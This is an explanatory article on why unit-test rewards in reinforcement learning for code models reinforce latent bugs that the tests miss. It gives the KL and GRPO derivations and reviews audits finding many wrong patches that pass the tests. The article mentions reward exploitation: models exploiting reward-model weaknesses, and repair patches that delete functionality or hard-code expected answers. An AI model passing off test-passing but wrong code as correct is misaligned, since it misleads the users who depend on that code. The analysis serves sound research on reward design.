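# Why unit-test rewards only push models to repair bugs that the tests can detect

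## How test results become a training reward, and the imitation problem they are meant to fix

A code model is a large language model that writes computer programs. Its training usually has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of existing text and code. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model writes programs, a computer runs them against tests, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make programs like those that passed more likely. The second stage matters for correctness because pretraining teaches the model to predict both good and faulty code, without distinguishing between them.

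### Pretraining copies the faults too

A model does well in pretraining when it gives high probability to whatever the programmer wrote next, including mistakes. Public code contains plenty of mistakes, and McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Inverse Scaling* that code with bugs is likely to precede more code with bugs, so predicting bugs can imitate the data better than predicting correct code. When a file is sloppy, a sloppy continuation is therefore the right answer by the standard of pretraining, even though the person who asked for the code wanted correct code.

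The best-known early demonstration of the imitation problem concerns Codex, a family of OpenAI models with up to 12 billion parameters, trained on 159 gigabytes of Python from the code-hosting site GitHub. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) took 30 small programming problems and wrote a solution with a subtle bug for each. The bugs were ordinary, such as an off-by-one count or a single mistyped character, and the code often ran without an error but gave a wrong answer. One function had to list the planets whose orbits lie between those of two named planets. The faulty version worked only if the planet nearer the Sun was named first, so for Earth and Mercury it returned nothing instead of Venus.

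The team then gave Codex prompts with a new problem to solve. In one condition, three correctly solved problems came first. In another, the three solutions were subtly buggy, and in a third there were no examples. Across 158 problems, Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap was larger for larger models. Adding a comment to the prompt with an instruction to write correct code, even if the earlier code had bugs, helped a little but did not close the gap.

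Larger Codex models wrote more correct code than smaller ones even after buggy prompts, according to McKenzie and colleagues, who ran a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. But the gap between a model's performance after buggy prompts and after clean ones grew with size. They classify this result as "unwanted imitation", because a larger model is better at predicting patterns in general, including bad ones. The Codex trend is not a reliable forecast for the systems of 2026. On a later family of models, 7 of the contest's 11 winning tasks reversed their trend at larger scale, and McKenzie and colleagues think it is hard to predict which way unwanted imitation will go. Later models did still copy bugs. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), Dinh, Zhao and colleagues found that one potential bug in the context cut a model's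 pass rate by more than half. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), 44.44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical bug that programmers had since fixed.

Chen and colleagues called the Codex result misalignment. They define a model as misaligned if it produces one output when the user would prefer another, even though it can produce the preferred output and can tell when users want each. Their evidence for the first capability is that Codex wrote better code after clean prompts. For the second, they assume that a little further training would easily teach the model to recognise an instruction to write correct code.

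Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the buggy prompts may have been so unlike the training data that Codex could not have written better code after them. The failure would then be one of competence. They think this played a small part at most, because GitHub holds a lot of poor code and they chose common kinds of bugs. That is a reasonable argument, but it isn't backed by a measurement. The distinction hardly matters to anyone using the model on an old, untidy codebase, since the output gets worse either way.

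The remedies they listed included cleaner pretraining data, labels for code quality, and further training on bug-free code, which is scarce because people find it so hard to write. They also listed reinforcement learning from human judgements of the code, with automated tests to help the judges assign the correct reward. Much of the later work uses tests alone to determine the reward. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, surveyed more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and found that rewards based on running the code still dominate.

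### What a test checks

A unit test is a short piece of code that calls one part of a program with a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. For the planet function, a test might pass in Jupiter and Neptune and check that the function returns Saturn and Uranus. A test suite is the whole set of tests used to judge a program. The program's tested behaviour consists of the inputs and outputs that the suite checks.

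Test suites vary a lot in size. HumanEval, the set of 164 problems that Chen and colleagues released with Codex, has an average of 7.7 tests per problem. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares two suites for the same tasks in MBPP, a collection of beginners' Python problems. The original suite has about 3 tests per task and the extended one has about 105. Some programs pass the original suite but fail the extended one.

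Coverage is the usual measure of how thoroughly a test suite exercises a program. Masud and colleagues mention three kinds. Line coverage is the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. Branch coverage is the share of possible decision outcomes that occur during the tests (each "if" has two). To measure mutation coverage, a tool plants small faults in the program and counts how many the tests catch.

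The first two kinds of coverage can be complete even when the code has a bug. For example, the faulty planet function could have two tests, the Jupiter and Neptune one and another with a misspelt planet, for which it should return an empty list. Together the tests run every line and take both branches, and both pass despite the bug. The programmer never wrote code for the case that fails, so there is no line for the tool to count.

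Tests have a large advantage over comparing the model's text with a reference solution, because a task has many correct solutions that look nothing like the reference. When Chen and colleagues scored Codex's programs by textual overlap with the reference, programs that behaved differently from it often scored higher than programs that behaved the same.

### From test result to reward

A test reward is a training reward that software computes by running the model's program against tests. The procedure in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026), a small study that trains on 311 of the MBPP problems, shows the usual loop in full:

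1. The training software picks a task, which consists of a description in words and a test suite.
2. The model writes several candidate programs for that task, four to begin with.
3. The software extracts the code from each response and runs it with the tests in an isolated process, with limits of 10 seconds and 2 gigabytes of memory so that an endless loop cannot stall the training.
4. Each candidate receives a reward. Here it is the proportion of tests passed, less a penalty if the code has a syntax error, crashes or runs out of time.
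5. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the better candidates become more likely and the worse ones less likely. Then the loop starts again.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an even simpler version as a teaching example. Its reward function runs a program against a set of tests and returns 1 if all of them pass within a time limit and 0 otherwise. The reward does not depend on how the program was written, whether its variable names make sense, or what it would do on an input outside the tests.

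All-or-nothing rewards of this kind can be harsh. *Zero2Repo* (2026), a benchmark in which models build whole software projects from nothing, has a task that a submission can fail even if it passes 387 of the 388 tests. A training reward based on that rule would treat one missed requirement the same as an empty submission. Partial credit would distinguish the two, but it may make little difference to what the model eventually learns. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compares the two schemes on a model with 7 billion parameters and reports that partial credit sped up early learning without improving final performance. The two versions of the model solved nearly the same training tasks, with a difference of only 97. Partial credit also changes only how the reward adds up test results, not what the tests check.

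The adjustment in step 5 needs a standard for judging results on each task, since passing an easy one means little. Older methods train a second model, a "critic", to estimate how well a response should do. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the critic and compares each program with the other candidates for the same task. The update makes a program more likely if it earns more than the group's average and less likely if it earns less. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that every token (word fragment) of an answer receives the same value. The update therefore judges the program as a whole, without identifying which line earned the result.

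The model therefore learns nothing from a group of candidates that all earn the same reward. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* deals with this by sampling more candidates, up to eight, until the rewards differ.

Large developers use the same method. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) sampled 16 answers to each question and scored answers to competition programming problems by running them against predefined test cases. It gave a separate reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. *CodeMidas* (2026) applied GRPO and test rewards, without a learned judge, to coding agents, which are models that work through a programming task in many steps.

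### Tests for changes to existing software

Most professional programming involves changing existing software, so an evaluation has to check both whether a change does its job and whether it breaks anything else. The standard format comes from *SWE-bench* (2023), a benchmark of 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects. Each problem starts from a real GitHub issue, typically a bug report, for which the project's developers have already accepted a fix. The model receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, and has to edit the code to resolve the issue.

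OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, which presents a later version of the benchmark, defines the two kinds of test that decide the outcome. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass after the developers' fix, so they check that the model has dealt with the issue. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, so they check that the model has not damaged unrelated functions. Every test in both sets must pass. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains that a partial fix therefore counts as a failure, as does a complete fix that breaks something else.

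The model does not see these tests while it works. Programming contest websites have long hidden their tests too, because anyone who can read the expected answers can write a program that outputs those answers and does nothing else.

OpenAI has since stopped reporting results on the Verified version. Its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that scores had come to reflect how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. That is a problem for measurement, but the same format is also used in training, where systems such as SWE-Gym and DeepSWE, both in the survey by Masud and colleagues, use test results to judge repairs.

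Pass-to-pass tests protect existing behaviour, whether or not it is correct. A model can leave a bug in old code and still pass if no test exposes it. When an old test expects the buggy result, repairing the bug makes the model fail.

### The apparent cure, and the argument against it

A model given the earlier prompt with buggy examples might write eight candidate programs for the new problem, six of which follow the examples and contain an off-by-one error. Pretraining favours those six because they are likelier continuations of the file. If a test detects the error, the six fail, the other two pass, and the update shifts the model towards the two, however unlikely they were as continuations. Over many thousands of tasks, the habit of matching bad code with bad code ought to fade, because the reward goes to code that works, whether or not it resembles earlier code. DeepSeek-AI had a similar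 hope for reasoning in general. It trained one version of its model without first showing it human-written examples, on the hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could find.

A test-based reward can lead a model to fix an error only if some test exposes it. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) reports that some training tasks have few test cases and incomplete coverage, which makes a plain pass-or-fail signal noisy. DeepSeek trained a reward model, a second network that predicts the verdict, and got better results with it on in-house problems. For DeepSeek-R1, the company went back to rules and tests because it had observed that models under large-scale training learn to exploit the weaknesses of a reward model.

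A test reward favours correct behaviour only where a test checks it. Two programs with the same tested behaviour earn the same reward, whatever else they do. The reward therefore doesn't push the model to remove a latent defect (a fault that no test in use reveals), a clumsy style or a mistake copied from the surrounding code. Matching the existing code may even increase the reward, because a codebase's tests largely check that it still behaves as it already does.

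## Why two programs that pass the same tests get the same push

Two programs that behave the same on the tests earn the same reward by definition. Under the usual training objective, the ratio of their probabilities ends up the same as in the base model, meaning the model before this round of reinforcement learning. If the base model writes a faulty version three times as often as a correct one, and both pass the tests, then the ideal trained model also writes the faulty version three times as often.

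### The test reward as a formula

Suppose a test suite has k inputs, u₁ to uₖ, with expected outputs v₁ to vₖ. Write y for a program and y(u) for its output on input u. The test reward is

R(y) = 1 if y(uᵢ) = vᵢ for every tested input uᵢ, and R(y) = 0 otherwise.

A crash or a time-out counts as a wrong output. The rule for changes to existing software has the same form. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks for coding agents.

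The formula gives a program one of two rewards, depending on whether it passes every test. A program that fails only on an input the tests don't cover therefore gets the same reward as a correct program.

Test results don't always match whether a program is correct. Zhang and colleagues call a wrong program with reward 1 a false positive, and a correct program with reward 0 a false negative. For example, a test in one SWE-Gym task relies on a private method that isn't named in the bug report, so a correct fix can fail because it lacks that method. False negatives also matter for training, but the argument about latent defects depends on false positives.

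### An example with the last n rows

Suppose a Python file already has a helper that returns the last n rows of a list with `items[-n:]`. A negative index counts from the end, so `items[-3:]` returns the last three rows. But when n is 0, `-n` is also 0, so the helper evaluates `items[0:]` and returns the whole list instead of an empty one.

The model's task is to write a similar function elsewhere in the file, for example one that returns the n most recent entries of a log. The tests call it with n = 1 and n = 3. Suppose the base model's attempts fall into three kinds (the percentages are illustrative):

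- 40% are visibly wrong. They might use `items[:n]`, which takes the first n rows instead of the last.
- 45% copy the idiom from the existing helper, including its fault at zero.
- 15% handle zero correctly, for example with `items[-n:] if n > 0 else []`.

The visibly wrong programs earn 0. The copied idiom and the correct version both give the expected output for n = 1 and n = 3, so both earn 1.

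### Why the odds between passing programs stay the same

Many training methods combine the reward with a penalty for moving away from the base model. Without some such anchor, a model that learns to pass tests may lose other abilities. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the base model writes program y, and π(y) for the probability after training. The objective is to maximise

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

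where both sums run over all programs. The first sum is the expected reward, which here is just the chance of passing. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the trained model matches the base model. The number β sets the price of moving away.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best possible π. The probabilities have to sum to 1, so the derivation adds a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint. Differentiating with respect to π(y) and setting the result to zero gives

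R(y) − β (log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Since β and λ are the same for every program, this rearranges to log π(y) = log π₀(y) + R(y)/β + a constant. Taking exponentials,

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. The trained model therefore keeps the base model's probabilities, except that each program gets a multiplier that depends only on its reward.

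No other distribution scores as high on the objective. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the objective for any distribution equals β times the difference between log Z and that distribution's KL divergence from the formula above. The divergence is zero only when the distribution matches the formula. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this result to work in control theory by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), which the literature on language models largely rediscovered.

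To compare two programs, a and b, divide one probability by the other. Z cancels, leaving

π(a) / π(b) = π₀(a) / π₀(b) × exp((R(a) − R(b)) / β).

If both programs pass, R(a) − R(b) is zero, the exponential is 1, and the odds between them are the same as in the base model. This also holds for kinds of program, such as all the ways of writing the copied idiom, because every passing program gets the same multiplier.

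The value of β, the weight on the KL penalty, does not affect these odds. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that lowering β removes more of the failures but does not make the rarer of two equally rewarded answers more likely relative to the other.

The example uses 1/β = 3, so the multiplier is e³, or about 20.1, for a passing program and 1 for a failing one. The three kinds of program then have weights of 0.40, 9.04 and 3.01. Dividing each weight by their total of 12.45 gives the probabilities in the third row below.

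| Setting | Visibly wrong | Copies the idiom | Handles zero | Idiom to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 45% | 15% | 3 to 1 |
| 1/β = 1 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 3 to 1 |
| 1/β = 3 | 3% | 73% | 24% | 3 to 1 |
| β close to zero | 0% | 75% | 25% | 3 to 1 |
| 1/β = 3, with a test for n = 0 | 10% | 12% | 78% | 1 to 6.7 |

The training at 1/β = 3 succeeds by its own measure, raising the pass rate from 60% to 97%. Mroueh (2025) proves in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that repeated GRPO updates with a pass-or-fail reward and a KL penalty also raise the chance of success above the reference model's.

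The share of programs that are correct rises from 15% to 24%, but the share that pass the tests and give a wrong answer at n = 0 also rises, from 45% to 73%. The share that fail the tests falls by 37 percentage points, and the two passing groups grow in about their original ratio of three faulty programs to one correct program. Someone who calls the new function with n = 0 is now more likely to get a wrong answer with no error message.

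Adding a test for n = 0 makes the copied idiom fail and lose its multiplier, and the correct version rises to 78% with the same base model and the same penalty. The model could already write the correct version, but training needed a reward that distinguished it from the copied idiom.

Even then, all the programs that still pass get the same reward. A programmer might handle n = 0 with `items[len(items) - n:]`, which correctly returns an empty list. But if the list has two rows and n is 3, the expression becomes `items[-1:]` and returns one row instead of both. Unless a test asks for more rows than the list contains, this version earns the same reward as the correct one.

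### The same result in a GRPO update

The formula above describes an ideal end point. GRPO, the method from *DeepSeekMath*, moves towards higher reward in many small steps, and the tie between passing programs is there in each step. For every sampled program it computes an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The sign of the advantage gives the direction of the push. Suppose the model writes eight programs for the log task, of which three are visibly wrong, four copy the idiom and one handles zero. The three wrong programs fail and the other five pass, so the average reward is 0.625. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.625 × 0.375, about 0.484. Each passing program has an advantage of (1 − 0.625) / 0.484, or about +0.77, and each failing one has (0 − 0.625) / 0.484, or about −1.29.

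The correct program and the four copies of the idiom all get an advantage of +0.77. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* makes the same point about real training runs, where the advantage "carries no signal that separates them".

These figures use the standard deviation as defined in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the group size. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention, the group size and the variety of rewards in the group. Dividing by seven instead of eight would give +0.72 and −1.21. The passing programs tie under either convention.

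If the tests also covered n = 0, only one of the same eight programs would pass. Its advantage would be about +2.65, and the other seven would get −0.38 each. Those seven include the four copies of the idiom, which would now be pushed down instead of up.

### Without the penalty, the commoner program can pull ahead

Each passing sample gets the same push, so the kind of program that is sampled more often gets a larger total push. In the group of eight, the idiom gets +0.77 four times and the correct version gets it once. The KL penalty offsets this imbalance because it grows as the idiom rises further above its share in the base model. But *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* trains without this penalty, and Dymetman cites recent work that argues for dropping it as needlessly cautious.

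If only expected reward counts, many different models are equally good. A model that always copies the idiom has a pass rate of 100%, as does a model that always handles zero, or any mixture of the two. Dymetman describes the objective as completely flat over these possibilities. The outcome then depends on the route training takes from the base model.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work out that route for a simplified model. It has a separate score z for each possible outcome, and an outcome's probability is proportional to exp(z), an arrangement called a softmax. Training raises the expected reward by following its slope. For an outcome with probability p, that slope is p × a, where a is the outcome's reward minus the current average. The logarithm of the odds between outcomes i and j is the difference between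 their scores, so it changes at the rate

pᵢ aᵢ − pⱼ aⱼ.

When i and j earn the same reward, aᵢ and aⱼ are equal. If both are positive, the score of the more probable outcome rises faster. In the log example, the average reward starts at 0.6, so a is 0.4 for both passing kinds. The idiom's score rises at a rate of 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18, while the correct version's score rises at 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06.

Each version's score z rises at a rate proportional to that version's probability, so exp(−z) for the correct version minus exp(−z) for the idiom stays constant. By the time visible failures are down to 3%, the idiom has a probability of about 88% and the correct version about 9%. The odds in favor of the idiom have risen from 3 to 1 to roughly 9.5 to 1. The correct version rises briefly from 15% to about 16%, then falls below 15%, so in this case training on the tests makes correct code rarer. GRPO's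 division by the standard deviation changes how fast the probabilities move but, with large groups, not the values they pass through.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model of GRPO. In the model, when several kinds of good answer earn the same reward, the one that was most likely at the start eventually takes over. Sinha and colleagues also ran a small experiment on a two-dimensional grid with several equally rewarded regions. Training with GRPO concentrated most of the probability on one region, even with an extra term to encourage exploration.

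Sinha and colleagues describe this collapse as unavoidable and exponential, which is too strong for a pass-or-fail reward. As the failures disappear, the average reward approaches 1, so the advantage of every passing program approaches zero. In the log example, the odds keep growing, but eventually only in proportion to the square root of training time. A run that stops after a few hundred steps may not get far toward collapse.

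The two papers' remedies for lost variety would change the odds, but neither favours correct code. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward for good answers that the base model seldom gives, while Sinha and colleagues divide the reward by how common an answer is. Ideally, either method would change the 3-to-1 ratio of the idiom to the correct version into an even split. This helps here only because there is one faulty kind and one correct kind. With nine latent defects and one correct version, an even split would give the correct version a 10% share.

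### When every passing program in the group is wrong

So far, the correct version has appeared in the group and shared the credit. But with a base rate of 15%, about 27% of groups of eight samples will contain no correct program (0.85^8), and almost all of those groups will contain at least one copy of the idiom.

Suppose three programs in a group fail the tests and the other five use the faulty idiom and pass. The average reward and the advantages are the same as before, with +0.77 for each pass, but all of the upward push now goes to the faulty idiom. If seven programs fail and only one uses the idiom, that one gets +2.65, the same push that the correct version received under the better suite. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found that in 12 to 14% of groups with at least one passing program, every pass was a false positive.

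A test for n = 0 would stop the harm in these groups, but the model would not learn the correct version from them. All eight programs would fail, so all eight advantages would be zero and the group would have no effect. A reward can make the correct version more frequent only after it appears in a sample. If the base model never writes it, it cannot appear under Rad and colleagues' equations.

### What the calculation assumes

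The preserved odds depend on three simplifications: the test suite stays fixed, the tests are the only source of reward, and each program's probability can move independently of the others. These hold to very different degrees in real training.

Most training on tests uses a fixed suite, so the same wrong program passes the same weak tests on every attempt. Random noise is different and much less harmful. Rad and colleagues model a checker that sometimes gives the wrong verdict by chance, and they measure its quality as the pass rate of correct programs minus the pass rate of wrong ones. If this difference is positive, wrong programs die out in their model, and noise only slows this down. They found the predicted boundary at zero when they added artificial noise to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python.

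Their rule would be too optimistic in the log example. Correct programs always pass and 45 of every 85 wrong ones do, so the difference in pass rates starts at 0.47. But the wrong programs that pass all use the same idiom, and as training removes the wrong programs that fail, nearly all that remain use it. After training at 1/β = 3, the difference is down to 0.04, close to the point where Rad and colleagues predict no learning.

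Testing each attempt on fresh random inputs would give the two programs different average rewards. If the inputs included n = 0 in one attempt out of ten, the idiom's average reward would fall to 0.9. At 1/β = 3, that alone would lower the odds from 3:1 to about 2.2:1.

Developers often use other rewards as well, and these can favour one passing program over the other. A reward for putting the answer in the right format, as in DeepSeek-R1, has no such effect because both programs receive it equally. But even a small difference in reward can have a large effect, because in GX-Chen and colleagues' formula the odds between two programs grow exponentially with that difference. With β = 0.001, which they give as an example of a weak penalty, an advantage of 0.01 in reward multiplies the odds by about 22,000. A judge of code quality that detected the fault at zero could therefore strongly favour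 the version with a check. A small bonus for brevity could favour the idiom just as strongly, because it is shorter.

GRPO itself can introduce such a preference. The formula in *Klear-Reasoner* divides each response's contribution by its length, so every token of a shorter passing response gets a slightly larger push. *OR Else* describes Dr. GRPO, a variant designed to correct a length bias in the original.

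No real language model satisfies the assumption of independent programs. A model has no separate score for each program and generates all of them token by token from one set of parameters, so it may be unable to reach the ideal distribution even when the objective includes the penalty. Dymetman illustrates this with a toy case of five outputs, three of them valid. One candidate distribution produces valid outputs 93% of the time and stays close to the base model's proportions among them. Another produces valid outputs 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. With a weak enough penalty, the second scores higher. The output it favours was not the most common valid one in the base model, so a collapse of this kind could favour either the correct version of a program or the defective one.

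Shared parameters also mean that a push towards one program changes the probability of others, including programs for other tasks. A model rewarded for checking for zero where a test covers that case may start to check for it where no test does. The calculation excludes this possibility because it treats every program as a separate item.

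## Which bugs pass the tests, and how often

A test suite can miss a bug because no test tries the input that triggers it, no test runs the faulty branch, the tests run the faulty line without checking its result, or the program breaks a nearby feature that the tests don't cover. In recent audits of coding tasks, from about 1% to more than 40% of the programs that passed were wrong, depending on the tasks and on how the auditors defined "wrong".

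### Four ways a bug escapes

The simplest case is an input that no test tries. Django, a Python framework for building websites, needed a change to the way it gives a password to the database program PostgreSQL. The password goes into an environment variable, which has to be a string. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, compare the developers' fix with the patches (sets of edits to existing code) that coding agents wrote for the same task:

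```python
env["PGPASSWORD"] = str(passwd)   # the developers' fix
env["PGPASSWORD"] = passwd        # an agent's patch
```

The original test uses the password "secret", which is already a string, so a patch passes whether or not it converts the password to a string. The agent's version doesn't convert it, so it breaks when the password is stored as a number. Yu and colleagues found 25 patches that left out the conversion and still passed.

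A bug can also be in a branch that never runs during the tests. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, describe a patch to SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, that tries to catch an exception under a name that doesn't exist in that part of the program. In outline:

```python
try:
    other = convert(other)
except SympifyError:     # nothing defines this name
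    return False
```

Python looks up the name only when the conversion fails. The tests never make it fail, so the patch passes, but the program crashes the first time a user's value can't be converted.

In other cases, the faulty line does run, but the test ignores what it produces. Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026), in *Ockhamareto*, a paper on training models to write tests, point out that an assertion such as "is not None" can run much of a function while checking very little. For example:

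```python
def average(values):
    return sum(values) / (len(values) + 1)

def test_average():
    assert average([2, 4]) is not None
```

The function divides by one too many and returns 2 instead of 3. The test passes because 2 is not None.

Finally, a patch can do what the issue asks and damage something else. SymPy used to reject ordinary points with an error about imaginary coordinates if the user had switched off automatic evaluation. An agent dealt with this by skipping the check in that mode (simplified from Wang and colleagues):

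```python
if evaluate:                         # the agent added this line
    if any(im(a) for a in coords):
        raise ValueError("imaginary coordinates")
```

SymPy no longer raises the false alarm, so the fail-to-pass test passes. But with evaluation off, it now also accepts points with imaginary coordinates. The developers instead kept the check and corrected how it recognises imaginary numbers. The pass-to-pass tests did not detect the new bug because none of them used an imaginary coordinate with evaluation off.

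### Why line coverage overstates what a suite detects

The test for `average` has full line coverage because it runs the function's only line, but it would miss almost any mistake in that line. To detect a bug, a test has to run the faulty line, use an input for which the line gives a wrong result, and compare that result with the right one. Line coverage measures only whether the line ran. It is good at finding code that the tests can't be checking because they never run it, but high coverage doesn't mean that the tests check the code they run.

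Mutation testing measures detection more directly. A tool plants faults in copies of the program, and the mutation score, also called mutation coverage, is the share of those faults that the tests catch. Each altered copy is a mutant, and a test suite "kills" it if at least one test fails.

Suppose the tool starts from the correct line, `sum(values) / len(values)`, and makes three mutants. One multiplies instead of dividing, one adds 1 to the length, and one replaces `sum` with `max`. For the list [2, 4], they return 12, 2 and 2. The "is not None" test passes on all three, so its mutation score is zero. A test that requires the answer to be 3 kills all three, although line coverage is 100% with either test.

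Huang and colleagues cite studies in which mutation score correlates more closely with the detection of real faults than coverage does. Measuring it also takes more computation, because the test suite has to run again for every mutant.

The result depends on which program the tool alters. The correct version of the log function from the earlier example is `items[-n:] if n > 0 else []`. A mutant that changes `>` to `>=` brings back the fault at zero, and the tests with n = 1 and n = 3 don't kill it. The surviving mutant shows that the suite needs a test with n = 0. But if the tool starts from the faulty `items[-n:]`, there is no check for zero to alter, and the same two tests might kill every mutant. A suite can therefore get a perfect mutation score on a program that has a bug. It is better to judge a reward suite by mutating a fix that is known to be right.

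Yu and colleagues used both measures to strengthen the tests of SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks. They counted a task as strengthened if the new tests rejected at least one patch that had passed the old ones. A first round of tests, written by OpenAI's GPT-5, strengthened 190 tasks. Adding tests for relevant lines that still hadn't run raised the number to 198. This step had less to add because the first round had probably covered many of the lines already. GPT-5 then wrote mutants of the developers' fixes, and tests aimed at the mutants that survived raised the number to 251, revealing weaknesses in 53 tasks that the earlier steps had missed.

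One of these mutants was for Astropy, an astronomy library that had to start accepting the marker "NO" in any mix of upper and lower case. The developers' fix converts the text to capitals before comparing it. The mutant accepts only "NO" and "no", so a user who types "No" gets an error. The mutant runs the same lines as the real fix and passed every existing test, because those tests used only "NO" and "no".

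### Program repair before language models

Researchers in automated program repair met the same problem a decade ago. Their tools took a program with a failing test and searched for an edit that made the whole suite pass. Wang and colleagues recount the main findings. In 2015, Zichao Qi and colleagues found that most of the passing patches they analysed amounted to deleting functionality. In the same year, Edward Smith and colleagues showed that a second test suite, hidden from the repair tool, could help expose wrong patches. Another team checked 84 passing patches by hand and judged only 11 to be correct. Researchers came to call wrong patches that pass the tests "overfitting", because they fit the tests and not the intended behaviour.

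Those tools had access to the tests, whereas a coding agent working on a SWE-bench task does not, so Wang and colleagues warn that the old conclusions may not apply to agents. Reinforcement learning makes the two settings more alike because it rewards patches that pass the tests, even though the model can't read them.

### The SWE-Gym audit

A task usually enters a training collection after two checks. The original code must fail the tests, and the reference fix (the one the project's developers wrote) must pass them. Neither check shows whether a wrong patch would also pass. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues published an audit of SWE-Gym that measured how often wrong patches pass.

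They had Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, attempt each of 512 tasks eight times. The tasks came from the part of the collection that had already survived an audit for tests that reject correct fixes. The attempts produced 1,854 distinct passing patches, which then went through three steps:

1. Two models from different developers, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each labelled the patch correct, incorrect or uncertain. They saw the issue and relevant code, but neither the tests nor the reference fix.
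2. A model that labelled a patch incorrect also wrote counterexamples, which are short scripts meant to expose the error.
3. Software ran each script on the original code, on the code with the reference fix, and on the code with the patch. A script confirmed the error if the first two gave the same output and the patch gave a different one.

The team counted a patch as a false positive only if both models had labelled it incorrect and a counterexample had confirmed it.

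One task comes from pandas, a Python library for tables of data. The `into=` argument of its `to_dict` method lets the caller choose the type of dictionary returned, such as an ordered one. The 9-billion-parameter model wrote a patch that passed every original test but ignored this argument. A script that uses `into=` gives the same output before and after the developers' fix but a different output with the model's patch, so the patch broke a feature that already worked. Five of the six distinct patches that passed this task's tests were false positives.

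Across all the tasks, 484 of the 1,854 passing patches (26.1%) were false positives. Another 37.3% were undetermined, and both models called the remaining 36.6% correct. Of the 432 tasks with a passing patch, 224 had at least one false positive. False positives made up between 19% and 36% of the passing patches at every level of difficulty, measured by how many of the eight attempts passed. A developer therefore can't avoid them by choosing only easy or only hard tasks.

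The counting rule is conservative in two ways. It leaves out 172 patches that both models labeled incorrect, because no script confirmed the error. It also leaves out incomplete fixes by design, so the 26.1% covers only patches that broke something. An incomplete fix still fails on some input that the original code got wrong and the reference fix gets right. A script that tests such an input can't count as a counterexample, because the original code and the reference fix disagree on it.

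On the other hand, some of the 484 patches may actually be correct. Two members of the team judged 15 of these false positives without seeing the verdicts. One found 10 incorrect and the other found 12. If the same proportions held for all 484, the rate would be between 17% and 21%. Fifteen patches are too few for a firm correction. But the two models also differed a lot in strictness. Claude labelled 705 patches incorrect and GPT labelled 1,088, so it is unclear which patches should count as incorrect.

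### Wrong patches on SWE-bench Verified

Larger and more capable systems also submit wrong patches that pass the tests. Wang and colleagues examined 877 passing patches by three coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers edited along with their fix, so the team first ran all the test files in each project. This showed that 68 patches (7.8%) were wrong. In one, a new function for encoding Django session data produced output that the existing decoding function couldn't read. The project already had a test for this, but the benchmark didn't run it.

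The team then built a tool called PatchDiff to find differences in behaviour that no existing test would reveal. It finds functions that depend on the changed code, gives a language model both the agent's patch and the reference fix, and prompts it to write a test that passes on one and fails on the other. It runs each candidate test 20 times on both versions to filter out unstable ones. PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the passing patches.

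A differing patch may still be correct, since an issue may allow several behaviours. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand. They judged 22 to be certainly wrong and 4 to be correct, and could not decide on the other 51 because the issue lacked detail. From this they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, and that these patches had raised the agents' scores by about 6 percentage points. The 11% is better read as a minimum, because two thirds of the sample remained undecided.

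Half of the 22 wrong patches broke an existing function, as in the SymPy example with imaginary coordinates. Six fixed only part of the problem, three made harmful, unrelated changes, and two contained plain mistakes such as the undefined exception. In eight of the 22, the error was in something that the agent had added and the developers had not. Eleven of the 22 passed every test the developers had written for the project, so running the full suite would not have caught them.

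Yu and colleagues found a higher figure with their strengthened tests. They collected 11,041 passing patches by the 30 highest-ranked agents on the benchmark's leaderboard, and the new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete fixes, which could not be counted in the SWE-Gym audit.

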